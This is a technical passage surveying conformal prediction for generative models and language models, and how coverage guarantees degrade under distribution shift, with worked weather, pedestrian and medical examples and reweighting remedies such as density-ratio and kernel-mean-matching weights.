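Diffusion models have no simple formula for the density, but their training task can be used to score candidate outcomes. In *TRACE*, Fang, Tan and Huang (2026) add noise to a candidate outcome, have the network predict the noise, and average the squared prediction error over many noise levels and random draws. With suitable weights on the noise levels, this average differs from a bound on $-\log \hat p(y \mid x)$ only by a term that depends only on $x$. TRACE uses equal weights, so its ranking of outcomes only approximates the ranking by the bound.

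The guarantee holds for any number of random draws, but with few draws the score is noisy and the regions are less stable. The error in their volume shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Flow matching is a relative of diffusion that learns to move noise towards data along straight paths. In nine experiments, the version for flow matching had the smallest regions or came close to it.

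Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, return to plain samples but group them first. Their method, CP4Gen, draws 30 outcomes, sorts them into $K$ clusters, and computes each cluster's mean $\mu_k$, covariance $\Sigma_k$ and share of the samples $w_k$. The score is

$$s(x,y) = -\log \max_{k}\; w_k\, \mathcal N(y;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

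and the region is a union of at most $K$ ellipsoids. Using one round Gaussian of fixed width per sample would give the same ranking as the distance to the nearest sample, so both methods amount to estimating a density from samples.

On most datasets, CP4Gen needed less than a tenth as many pieces as the union of balls, and its regions were usually smaller. Yang and colleagues argue that simple regions are easier to use. A wind farm operator can act on a forecast of 10 to 20 metres per second more readily than on four intervals in that range with tiny gaps between them. For rainfall in Miami and Key West, which is strongly correlated, CP4Gen reduced the region's area by 14%, because an ellipse, unlike a disc, can follow the correlation. For average rainfall in the two hemispheres, which is weakly correlated, the reduction was 6%.

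The rainfall data came from a climate simulation with 18,432 grid cells, but Yang and colleagues reduced each map to between two and four numbers before building regions, partly so that they could measure the regions' volumes. A region for the whole map could have the same guarantee, but it would have too many dimensions to visualize directly. *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions* (2026) proposes generating examples from the region's boundary by following a flow that converges to the boundary from almost any starting point.

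### Comparison on a bimodal example

Suppose a pedestrian at a junction turns left or right with equal probability. Ten seconds later they are about 5 metres to the left ($-5$) or 5 metres to the right ($+5$), with a standard deviation of 1 metre around either position. The table gives the 90% region that each score produces with a very large calibration set. The model is correct unless stated otherwise.

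| Score | Region | Total length | Coverage, left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | −6.28 to 6.28 | 12.6 m | 90%, 90% |
| Density | within 1.645 of −5 or 5 | 6.6 m | 90%, 90% |
| Density, half the true spread | within 1.645 of −5 or 5 | 6.6 m | 90%, 90% |
| Two clusters | within 1.645 of −5 or 5 | 6.6 m | 90%, 90% |
| Nearest of 1,000 samples | about 100 short pieces | 7.8 m | 90%, 90% |
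| Latent distance | −6.28 to 6.28 | 12.6 m | 90%, 90% |
| Density, right turn given 10% | within 2.48 of −5 or 1.32 of 5 | 7.6 m | 99%, 81% |
| Density, right turn missing | −15.84 to 5.84 | 21.7 m | 100%, 80% |

Absolute error is a poor score here because the mean prediction is 0, where the pedestrian almost never is. Scoring by the model's density instead gives a region that covers the two stretches where the pedestrian is likely to be. Halving the model's spread does not change the calibrated region.

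The union of balls is about 19% longer than necessary, and more samples do not remove the excess. Isolated samples in the tails get intervals as long as those in the centre, while some gaps near the centre remain uncovered. With 1,000 samples, each interval extends about 1.2 centimetres to either side of its sample. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for a single Gaussian. As the number of samples grows, the clustered regions approach the smallest possible size, but the union of balls does not.

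The latent distance does as badly as the absolute error because a connected region on a line that covers both groups must include the gap between them. The centre of the noise maps to 0, the least likely point between the two groups. In two dimensions, a narrow strip can connect the groups, which may be why CONTRA did well on the mixture of Gaussians.

The last two rows show the effect of a bad ranking. A model that gives right turns a probability of 10% produces a region about 15% longer than necessary, and its misses fall mostly on people who turn right. A model trained without any right turns can rank positions only by their distance from $-5$. To include enough of the people on the right, its region must extend almost 11 metres in both directions, so it includes a long stretch on the far left where nobody walks. This region is longer than the one based on the absolute error and still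 misses 20% of right turns. Overall coverage is 90% in every row, so an engineer who checked only the average would not notice the difference.

### Language models

A language model has too many possible outputs to list and compare with a cut-off. Many of them may also be correct, such as different programs that pass the same tests. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) therefore calibrate how many answers to generate so that at least one is acceptable.

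For each calibration question, their method, Generative Prediction Sets, generates up to 25 answers and records the number $k$ needed to get the first acceptable one, or 26 if all of them fail. A separate small model estimates from the question alone the probability $\hat g(x)$ that a single answer is acceptable. If this estimate were exact, the number of answers needed for a success probability of $1-\alpha$ would be

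$$\hat k(x) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln\,(1-\hat g(x))} \right\rceil$$

With $\hat g(x) = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this gives $\hat k(x) = 4$ answers. The nonconformity score is the shortfall, $\max\{0,\, k - \hat k(x)\}$, and the method adds the calibrated cut-off to $\hat k(x)$ for every new question. If the cut-off is 3, the model generates seven answers in this example. If the total exceeds 25, the method abstains.

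An abstention counts as a set of all possible answers, which must include an acceptable one, so the guarantee can hold even if the method abstains often. Some abstention is unavoidable with a strict target. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, produced a correct answer within 25 attempts on about 85% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, so no method could reach a 90% target without abstaining on some. An earlier method, Conformal Language Modeling, abstains on either all questions or none, and on MATH it abstained on all of them at targets above 80%.

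Shahrokhi and colleagues also measured how often their method both answered and included an acceptable answer in its set. At a target of about 90%, this share was at least 45% on each of three datasets: MATH, a collection of school mathematics problems, and a collection of trivia questions. The method did less well on programming tasks, probably because the small model had only 150 training examples. The answer set does not indicate which answer is right. A programmer can run the tests on each program, but someone with seven answers to a trivia question still has to choose among them.

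### From regions to whole distributions

A flood manager may want to know the probability of more than 40 millimetres of rain, which a 90% prediction interval doesn't provide. In *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*, Wang, Tzeng and colleagues (2026) reweight a model's samples to form a better-calibrated distribution.

Their method, CPIT, first uses held-out cases to correct the samples' average and spread. It then sorts the $m$ corrected samples for each calibration case and finds the position of the true outcome among them. If the model is right, all $m+1$ positions are equally common. If outcomes fall just below the 90th sample twice as often as they should, that sample gets about twice the usual weight in new forecasts. No sample can receive the weight for the position above the largest sample, so the method can understate extremes unless one smooths the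 distribution.

The conformal guarantee applies to the calibrated rank of a new outcome. Intervals taken from the weighted samples have only approximate coverage, and an exact guarantee requires another round of calibration on separate data. In a simulation with a generator that was biased and too narrow, the raw 90% intervals had a length of 0.37 and covered 44% of outcomes. Calibrating them directly gave 90% coverage but increased the length to 0.97. Correcting the bias first gave the same coverage with a length of 0.51, so the generator's poor ranking of outcomes had nearly doubled the length. CPIT's intervals had a length of 0.49 and covered 89%.

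A generator's intervals can have good coverage at one level even when its distribution is wrong. In another simulation, the generator drew symmetric samples for a skewed outcome. Its 90% intervals covered 92% of outcomes, but its quantiles were off by 7.6 percentage points on average. CPIT reduced that error to 1.2 points.

Wang and colleagues also applied CPIT to 24-hour rainfall forecasts from a European weather model that produces 50 samples per forecast. In four grid cells over parts of Taiwan, the raw 90% intervals covered 73% to 82% of outcomes. CPIT with the most flexible bias correction covered 87% to 90%. More than 80 millimetres of rain fell only about four to seven times per cell in the 1,241 test cases, too few to judge the probabilities for the heaviest storms. The test cases were also chosen at random from the same five years as the calibration cases, whereas a forecaster can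 calibrate only on past weather.

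## How coverage falls when the data change

A forecaster calibrates prediction intervals on past weather but uses them on future days, when the weather or the model's errors may be different. If they are, the coverage guarantee no longer applies, and coverage can fall slightly, fall to zero or even rise, depending on how the scores change.

### The step that needs exchangeability

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, restate the rank argument behind the guarantee in a way that isolates the step that fails. They pool the $n$ calibration scores with the score of the new case, and call a case "strange" if its score lies above the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the pool. At most $\alpha(n+1)$ cases can be strange. With 99 calibration days and a 90% target, at most ten of the 100 days can be strange, and this limit holds for any 100 scores. The region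 misses the outcome exactly when the new case is strange.

Only the next step relies on exchangeability, which makes all 100 days equally likely to be strange. The new day therefore has at most a 10% chance of being strange. If the new day is stormy and the other 99 were calm, at most ten days are still strange, but the new day is very likely to be one of them.

### A bound on the loss

Barber and colleagues limit the damage by swapping the new case with a calibration case. Let $R$ be the list of all $n+1$ scores, and $R^i$ the same list after the new case and case $i$ have traded places. The new case is strange in $R$ exactly when position $i$ is strange in $R^i$. The swap changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance $d_{TV}$, so

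$$P(\text{new case strange}) = P(i \text{ strange in } R^i) \le P(i \text{ strange in } R) + d_{TV}(R, R^i)$$

Now average over all $n+1$ positions. The counting argument limits the average of the first term on the right to $\alpha$, which leaves

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(R,R^i)$$

This holds for any data. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero and the usual coverage guarantee holds.

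For independent cases, the swap distance is at most $2d_i - d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case $i$'s score and the new score. The factor of two arises because a swap puts two cases in the wrong place. When all the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler argument shows that coverage falls by at most $d$, the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. The cut-off doesn't depend on the new case, and at any fixed cut-off the shift changes the new case's coverage by at most $d$.

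In the weather example, calibration widened the interval to ±3.29 degrees, which covers 90% of days when the errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Suppose the standard deviation now doubles again, to 4 degrees, while the model and the interval stay the same. With $Z$ a standard Gaussian variable, coverage is

$$P(|4Z| \le 3.29) = P(|Z| \le 0.8225) \approx 0.59$$

Coverage is 59%, the same as before calibration, because the interval is again half as wide as it should be. Coverage falls by 0.31, and the total variation distance between the old and new errors is 0.32, so the simple bound is almost exact. The bound with the factor of two would allow a loss of up to 0.54. The next table gives results for changes of different sizes.

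| New standard deviation | Coverage of ±3.29° | Change in coverage | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 99.9% | +0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2° (no change) | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 3° | 73% | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| 4° | 59% | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| 8° | 32% | −0.58 | 0.58 |

Halving the standard deviation produces the same distance as doubling it, but coverage rises. Barber and colleagues prove a similar upper bound on coverage, and note that without further assumptions one can't know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall.

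The bound subtracts from coverage rather than multiplying the error rate, so a shift can increase the error rate by a much larger factor when the coverage target is high. A 99% interval for the original errors is ±5.15 degrees. When the standard deviation doubles, its coverage falls to 80%, so it misses 20 times as often as intended. The 90% interval misses about four times as often as intended.

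### Why the scores matter more than the raw data

One can also measure the distance between the complete old and new data, including inputs and outcomes, but the resulting bound is often useless. Suppose a weather station starts recording humidity on a different scale, and the forecasting model ignores humidity. The old and new inputs have no values in common, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound allows coverage to fall to zero. Yet coverage stays the same because the forecast errors do not change. In general, computing a score from the data cannot increase the distance, because every event about the scores is also an event about the data.

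The earlier example is less extreme. The share of night photographs rises from 10% to 50%, and the distance is 0.4. If the regions contain the right label for 92% of day photographs and 72% of night photographs, coverage falls from 90% to 82%. This 8-point loss is a fifth of the maximum possible at that distance, 40 points.

Coverage can also stay good when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. Barber and colleagues consider a sequence of coin tosses in which the probability of heads alternates between 51% and 49%. A long enough sequence is easy to tell apart from any exchangeable one, but swapping two tosses is almost undetectable, and coverage falls by at most four percentage points.

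Even the total variation distance between scores can overstate the loss of coverage. It is the largest difference in probability over all events, whereas coverage depends only on whether a score lies below a cut-off. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, replace it with a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The ordinary version is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to all values up to the same point. Theirs uses intervals with two endpoints instead. It is never larger than the total variation distance, and at most twice the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

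Applying their bound to independent calibration scores from one distribution means finding the new score's percentile in that distribution. If the scores are continuous and there is no shift, this percentile is uniform between 0 and 1. Under a shift, coverage falls by at most the modified distance between the percentile's actual distribution and the uniform one.

The improvement can be large. If the temperature errors are rounded to the nearest tenth of a degree, the total variation distance rises to 1, because a continuous distribution gives no probability to exact tenths, while the modified distance is only about 0.04. But when the standard deviation doubles, both distances between the absolute errors are 0.32, so the new bound is no better than the old one.

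Paul and Kuchibhotla also consider calibration cases that come from different distributions. Their bound compares the new case's distribution with the average of the calibration distributions, so deviations in opposite directions can cancel, but it adds a penalty for the individual deviations. If each of 1,000 calibration cases has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.1 from the new one, the penalty is at least 0.16. At a distance of 0.2 it is at least 0.63, which is worse than the 0.36 from Barber and colleagues' bound if the total variation distances are also 0.2.

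Paul and Kuchibhotla say the practical utility of such corrections for conformal prediction is debatable, because the distance between two fixed distributions doesn't shrink as the calibration set grows. Computing the scores of new cases also requires their outcomes, and anyone who has those outcomes can count how often the regions contain them. The bounds are therefore more useful for explaining a loss of coverage than for certifying in advance that it will be small.

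### Giving recent cases more weight

A user may still know roughly which calibration cases resemble the new one. Barber and colleagues use such knowledge by giving each calibration case a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, while the new case has weight 1. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the cases up to and including it hold a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. The new score is unknown, so it counts as infinitely large. The loss of coverage is then at most

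$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{TV}(R,R^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}$$

which is small if the cases with large distances have small weights. For data that arrive over time, a natural choice is $w_i = \rho^{\,n+1-i}$ with $\rho$ slightly below 1. With $\rho = 0.99$, the weight halves about every 69 steps into the past.

Suppose the distribution drifts slowly, so that the total variation distance between the distributions of two cases is at most 0.0001 times the number of steps between them. With 2,000 independent calibration cases and equal weights, the bound on the loss of coverage is 0.20. With weights that shrink by a factor of $\rho = 0.99$ for each step into the past, it is $2 \times 0.0001/(1-0.99) = 0.02$. If the distribution instead changed abruptly $k$ steps ago, the bound with these weights is $\rho^k$, which is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 300.

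Making the weights decay faster lowers the bound on coverage loss, but fewer cases then determine the cut-off, so intervals become more variable and often wider. For a 90% target, any $\rho$ of 0.9 or less gives an infinite interval, because the past cases hold less than 90% of the total weight. Setting all the weights to zero eliminates the coverage loss but makes every interval infinite.

The guarantee still holds with these weights when the data are exchangeable, as long as the weights are chosen without looking at the data, for example from a case's position in time or space. Density-ratio weights, which correct for a known covariate shift, don't meet this condition because they depend on the inputs.

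Barber and colleagues tested the method with full conformal prediction and linear regression, aiming for 90% coverage. In one variant, they also gave recent cases more weight when fitting the regression. The guarantee for this variant requires randomly swapping the new case's place with another's before fitting. The table gives coverage, with the average interval width in brackets where reported.

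| Data | Equal weights | Weighted cut-off | Weighted cut-off and regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no change | 90.0% (3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Simulation, two abrupt changes | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Simulation, gradual drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% (0.639) | 90.8% (0.652) | 90.8% (0.663) |
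| County election results | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The electricity data record prices and demand in two Australian states over two and a half years, and the task was to predict how much electricity flowed between them. Coverage with equal weights fell well below the target in the middle of the period, when the flow was noisier. Shuffling the 3,444 time points made them exchangeable and eliminated the drop in coverage, which is good evidence that change over time had caused it. On the original data, weighting the regression as well gave narrower intervals than equal weights did, because the model adapted to the change.

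For the election, Barber and colleagues predicted the change in each county's Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020. They used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the other 1,957, as a forecaster might on election night. They gave more weight to counties whose population had resembled the new county's in 2016, since time decay makes little sense here. The weighting recovered only about half of the lost coverage, evidently because counties with similar populations did not vote similarly enough across time zones.

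### Losses in practice

How far coverage falls depends heavily on whether the new cases overlap with the old ones. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with a target coverage of 95%. They first split the data at random, then skewed the test cases towards one end of a physical variable, and finally tested on conditions that were rare or absent in training. In the final test, for example, the models had to predict the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, or a power plant's output on hotter days. The table gives average coverage for three conformal methods and two without calibration.

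| Method | Random split | Partial overlap | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, absolute error | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Conformal, quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Conformal, Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Gaussian process alone | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% |

Under hard shift, the uncalibrated ensemble had higher coverage than two of the conformal methods, and calibration barely improved the Gaussian process, a model whose stated uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Coverage also varied widely between datasets. Across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, it averaged 46% on the five datasets where the models had to extrapolate, and 81% on the two where the inputs overlapped but their relation to the outcome changed.

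One of those two datasets came from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian street. Lawal and colleagues trained and calibrated on data from before December and tested on the following winter. The Gaussian process covered at least 93% of held-out hours from before December, but only 69% to 74% of hours in each month from December to March. Checking the range of each input would have revealed little, because at most 1.6% of any input's winter values lay outside its earlier range.

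Coverage can fall without any change in conditions if the calibration cases are too similar to the training cases. Lawal and colleagues drew calibration measurements at random from a dataset of aircraft engines, so the model had already trained on other measurements from the same engines. Its errors on these engines were smaller than on new ones. With the absolute-error score, coverage on new engines was 90%, compared with 96% when they calibrated on engines kept out of training. In the worst range of remaining engine life, coverage was 78%, compared with 90%.

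Coverage falls similarly for language models as questions become less familiar. In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) use conformal cut-offs to decide how many answers a model should generate during training. They trained and calibrated Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on school mathematics questions with a target coverage of 88%. Its answer sets contained the right answer for 87.9% of new questions of the same kind, 83.6% of algebra questions from competitions, 76.8% of a broader set of competition questions and 70.4% of graduate-level science questions.

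Fayyazi and colleagues compare these figures with the simple bound, which subtracts one total variation distance. They estimate the distance to the science questions as 0.29 and conclude that coverage should be at least 58.5%. But they estimate the distance from a few features of the questions, such as how often the model solves them, so the true value may be larger and 58.5% is not a guaranteed minimum.

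Coverage also depends heavily on the choice of score. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) calibrated image classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a coverage target of 90% and tested them on four variants of ImageNet. They built the classifiers by adding a final layer to large pretrained networks, but do not say clearly whether they trained this layer on ImageNet or on each variant. The table gives the range of coverage for the networks DINOv2, CLIP and VICReg.

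| Test images | Label probability | Cumulative probability | Cumulative, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 87–88% | 86–89% | 87–88% |
| Sketches | 83–88% | 88–90% | 83–89% |
| Art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 76–89% | 90–93% | 74–89% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult (ImageNet-A) | 53–65% | 88–91% | 51–73% |

The label-probability score is one minus the probability of the label. The cumulative score adds up the probabilities of all labels that the classifier ranks above the given label, plus a random part of that label's own probability. The third score adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking, which keeps the prediction regions small. The lowest coverage on ImageNet-R, 74.2%, comes from VICReg with this penalty.

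Fillioux and colleagues recommend the cumulative score because it kept coverage close to the target, but its regions were very large. On ImageNet-A they contained 25 to 60 labels on average, compared with 8 to 13 on ordinary photographs. For every network, at least one class in ImageNet-A also had practically no coverage. The near-target coverage is encouraging, but it may not hold for other networks or images, because the coverage guarantee does not apply to any of the variants.

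Coverage also fell far below the target in a medical study. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease, using records from a hospital in India. Of the 400 patients, 62.5% had the disease. With a target of 90%, coverage was between 80% and 98% on 61 held-out patients, but between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, of whom 23.7% had the disease.

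The difference in disease frequency can't explain the loss of coverage on its own. If nothing else had changed, the total variation distance between the two populations would be 0.625 − 0.237 = 0.388, and coverage could not fall by more than that, but the observed losses are between 0.57 and 0.76. Seven of the 24 inputs were also missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian patients, who were mostly ill. The regions from logistic regression contained exactly one label each and were right for 23.7% of patients, as if the model had diagnosed everyone with kidney disease. Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test, not a proper external validation, which seems right given the small cohort and the missing inputs.

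### Small regions on strange inputs

Prediction regions do not necessarily grow when the model predicts poorly. Calibration fixes the cut-off in advance, so a region grows only if more outcomes have scores below that cut-off. If the score is the absolute error, the interval has the same width for every input, so the weather forecaster's interval stays at ±3.29 degrees however large the errors become.

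Some classifier scores limit how many labels a region can contain. With the label-probability score and a cut-off of 0.7, a region can contain at most three labels, because each needs a probability of at least 0.3. If the cut-off is below 0.5, as it may be for an accurate classifier, each region contains one label or none, no matter how strange the input is.

In the kidney study, a region containing both labels would have indicated doubt, but the average region for the Boston patients contained between 0.47 and 1 label, depending on the model. The model with the smallest regions gave empty regions for 53% of the Boston patients, compared with about 3% of the Indian patients, so a hospital that counted empty regions might have noticed the problem. Counting them would not have helped with logistic regression, which produced no empty regions in Boston.

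Region size and coverage can also fall together. With the cumulative score, CLIP's regions shrank from an average of 9.5 labels on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 6.8 on ImageNet-V2, while coverage fell from 90% to 86%. With the label-probability score, DINOv2's regions grew only slightly on ImageNet-A, from 1.4 labels to 1.6, although coverage was only 65%.

Lawal and colleagues show how coverage can fall for models built from decision trees. Such a model divides the inputs into ranges, and its prediction and interval stay constant beyond the last division. For buildings with more glass than any in training, two tree-based models predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value they had learned for the most glazed buildings in the training data. The true average was 25.4. The conformal intervals around these predictions contained the true load for 3%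 or 4% of these buildings.

Intervals that widen under shift may widen by the wrong amount. Under hard shift, the ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were too narrow and covered only 60% of outcomes. On a dataset about ship engines, one Gaussian process covered every test case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the range of outcomes. When Lawal and colleagues chose a different version of the model based on its performance on familiar data, coverage fell to 80%. The familiar data contained no information about how quickly the intervals should widen beyond them.

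### Answers the model doesn't know

A classifier's region can contain only labels from its list. If the true class is missing from the list, as when a classifier of animals and vehicles receives a picture of a house number, even a region with every label is wrong. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the cases in use belong to such classes, and coverage of the known classes is $c$. Overall coverage is then

$$(1-\pi)\,c \;\le\; 1-\pi$$

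If 10% of cases are unknown and the regions cover 90% of the rest, overall coverage is 81%. Raising the cut-off until every region contains all the labels would increase it only to 90%. By contrast, the pedestrian model trained without right turns could still produce a region that included them, because it gave every position some density.

The guarantee would hold again if the calibration set contained unknown classes in the same proportion and their true labels counted as having infinite scores. With 5% unknown cases and a 90% target, the cut-off would rise until the regions covered about 95% of the known cases. With more than 10%, the cut-off would be infinite, and the region would have to include every possible class, even those the model has no label for. In practice, however, the calibration set often contains no unknown classes because nobody anticipated them.

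Coverage is similarly limited for regions built from a language model's sampled answers, such as GPT-4o mini's answers to competition problems. Fayyazi and colleagues point out that coverage can't exceed the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once.

Images from unknown classes can also get ordinary-looking regions. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues tested averaged 80% confidence on images of house numbers. With a score based on label probabilities, many of those images would therefore get a region with a single label, such as "ship", as an easy photograph of a ship would.

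## Ways to restore coverage under shift

No method can guarantee useful prediction regions after an arbitrary change in the data, so every method for restoring coverage replaces exchangeability with another assumption or with data from the new setting. The methods below are ordered from those that assume the most about the shift to those that assume almost nothing, which need the outcomes of new cases.

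### Reweighting the calibration cases

Suppose a weather forecaster calibrates on 1,000 days, of which 900 were settled and 100 unsettled. As before, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on settled days and 4 degrees on unsettled days. A large calibration set with this mix gives a 90% interval of ±2.02 degrees, which covers 96% of settled days and 39% of unsettled days. In a stormy season when half the days are unsettled, coverage falls to 67%.

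If the errors on each kind of day follow the same distribution as before, this is covariate shift. The density ratio $w$ is 0.56 for settled days and 5 for unsettled ones, the same as for the day and night photographs. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use these ratios as weights. For a new input $x$, calibration case $i$ and the new case get the shares

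$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1}(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

The cut-off is the same weighted quantile as with the fixed weights of Barber and colleagues, and the new case's score again counts as infinite.

The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose all $n+1$ cases are visible, but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, case $i$ is the new one with probability $p_i$, its share of the total weight. The new score therefore lies at or below the weighted cut-off with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for any model, any score and any number of calibration cases. The weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor, which cancels. Coverage has no matching upper bound, because a single case can hold a large share.

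In the stormy season, the 900 settled days have a total weight of 500, and so do the 100 unsettled days. The interval grows to about ±5.13 degrees and covers 90% of days, but this coverage is still only marginal, with practically 100% on settled days and 80% on unsettled ones. Calibrating the two kinds of day separately, where possible, would still give 90% on both. Weighting is more useful when the inputs vary continuously rather than falling into a few groups.

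Weighting also makes the cut-off less certain. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative is

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

where the calculation uses the unrounded weight of 5/9. The forecaster has 1,000 days of data but only 100 of them tell anything about half of the new season.

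The method stops giving useful intervals when the calibration data contain too few unsettled days. If only four of the 1,000 calibration days had been unsettled, each would have a weight of 125. A new unsettled day would then hold 125/1,125, or 11%, of the total weight, which exceeds the tolerated 10%, so its interval would be infinite. With no unsettled days, the ratio is infinite, and reweighting the settled days cannot supply the missing errors. The guarantee therefore requires that every kind of input encountered in use could also have occurred in the calibration data.

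### Estimating the density ratio

The true ratio is rarely known. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If $\hat p(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is new, the weight is

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{\hat p(x)}{1-\hat p(x)}$$

because these odds are proportional to the density ratio.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this weighting on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with five inputs such as frequency and angle of attack. They created a shift by resampling the test cases with known weights and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and using weights estimated by either logistic regression or a random forest, which averages many decision trees, raised it to 91.0%. The random forest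 sometimes gave much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases it also gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted data, which would have made the weight infinite, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

The experiment was favourable because it had only five inputs and the true ratio had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Estimating the ratio for photographs runs into the same difficulty as judging densities in high dimension. The same ratio would rank unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and the only advantage here is having samples from the new distribution. A flexible classifier may separate two collections of photographs completely. It then gives almost every calibration case a weight near zero, and a handful of cases determine the cut-off.

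Sometimes the density ratio of the full inputs doesn't have to be estimated. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of predicting life expectancy from a person's genetic measurements when the mix of ancestries has changed. If the distribution of genetic measurements within each ancestry group is the same as before, the density ratio for the ancestry groups is enough.

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching to choose weights without estimating the ratio at each point. The weights lie between 0 and a fixed limit, and are chosen so that each function in a large family of smooth functions has nearly the same average over the weighted calibration inputs as over the new inputs. The paper bounds the coverage error by the sum of a term for the remaining mismatch and a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat n}$. Closer matching reduces the first term but may concentrate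 the weight on fewer calibration points, which increases the second. The bound is more useful for understanding this trade-off than for guaranteeing coverage, since the second term alone is 0.33 with $\hat n = 360$ and 95% confidence.

They tested the method on five molecular datasets, using the 15% of molecules furthest from the average to represent the shifted distribution. The table gives the gap between actual and target coverage in percentage points, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%. The kernel density estimate uses features reduced to eight dimensions.

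| Property predicted | No weights | Classifier | Kernel density | Matching | Matching, half answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations | 16.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity | 40.9 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Crosses blood–brain barrier | 42.4 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Toxic to the heart | 3.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Inhibits HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV data, classifier weights made coverage worse than no weights. The last column shows a selective version, which makes predictions only for new molecules that resemble the calibration data closely enough and leaves out the other half. Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that it reduces the coverage gap by more than half compared with kernel density weights, but the two methods were not evaluated on the same molecules. Without selection, the reduction is about a fifth. On the blood–brain barrier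 data, coverage was still off by 21 points for the selected molecules.

### Coverage for one calibration set

Even with the true ratio, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, studies the coverage a user gets from the one set they have. For large calibration sets, its variance is at most about $\sigma^2/n$, where

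$$\sigma^2 = \alpha^2 K^2 + (1-2\alpha)\,\Lambda(\alpha)$$

$K^2$ is the average density ratio in the new population. $\Lambda(\alpha)$ adds up the ratio only over the share $\alpha$ of the new population where it is highest. The second term reflects the worst case, where all the misses fall on the inputs with the largest weights.

The stormy season is such a case, since almost all misses occur on unsettled days. $K^2$ is 2.78, $\Lambda(0.1)$ is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.43, so coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. Unweighted calibration with only 210 cases would give the same standard deviation. The rule of thumb gave 360 cases because it does not account for any link between the weights and the scores.

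Pournaderi raises the level of the weighted quantile so that coverage reaches the target for a fraction $1-\delta$ of calibration sets. The main term of the increase is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. For the forecaster with $\delta = 0.05$, the full formula adds 5.4 percentage points to the level, which widens the interval from ±5.13 to about ±6.75 degrees.

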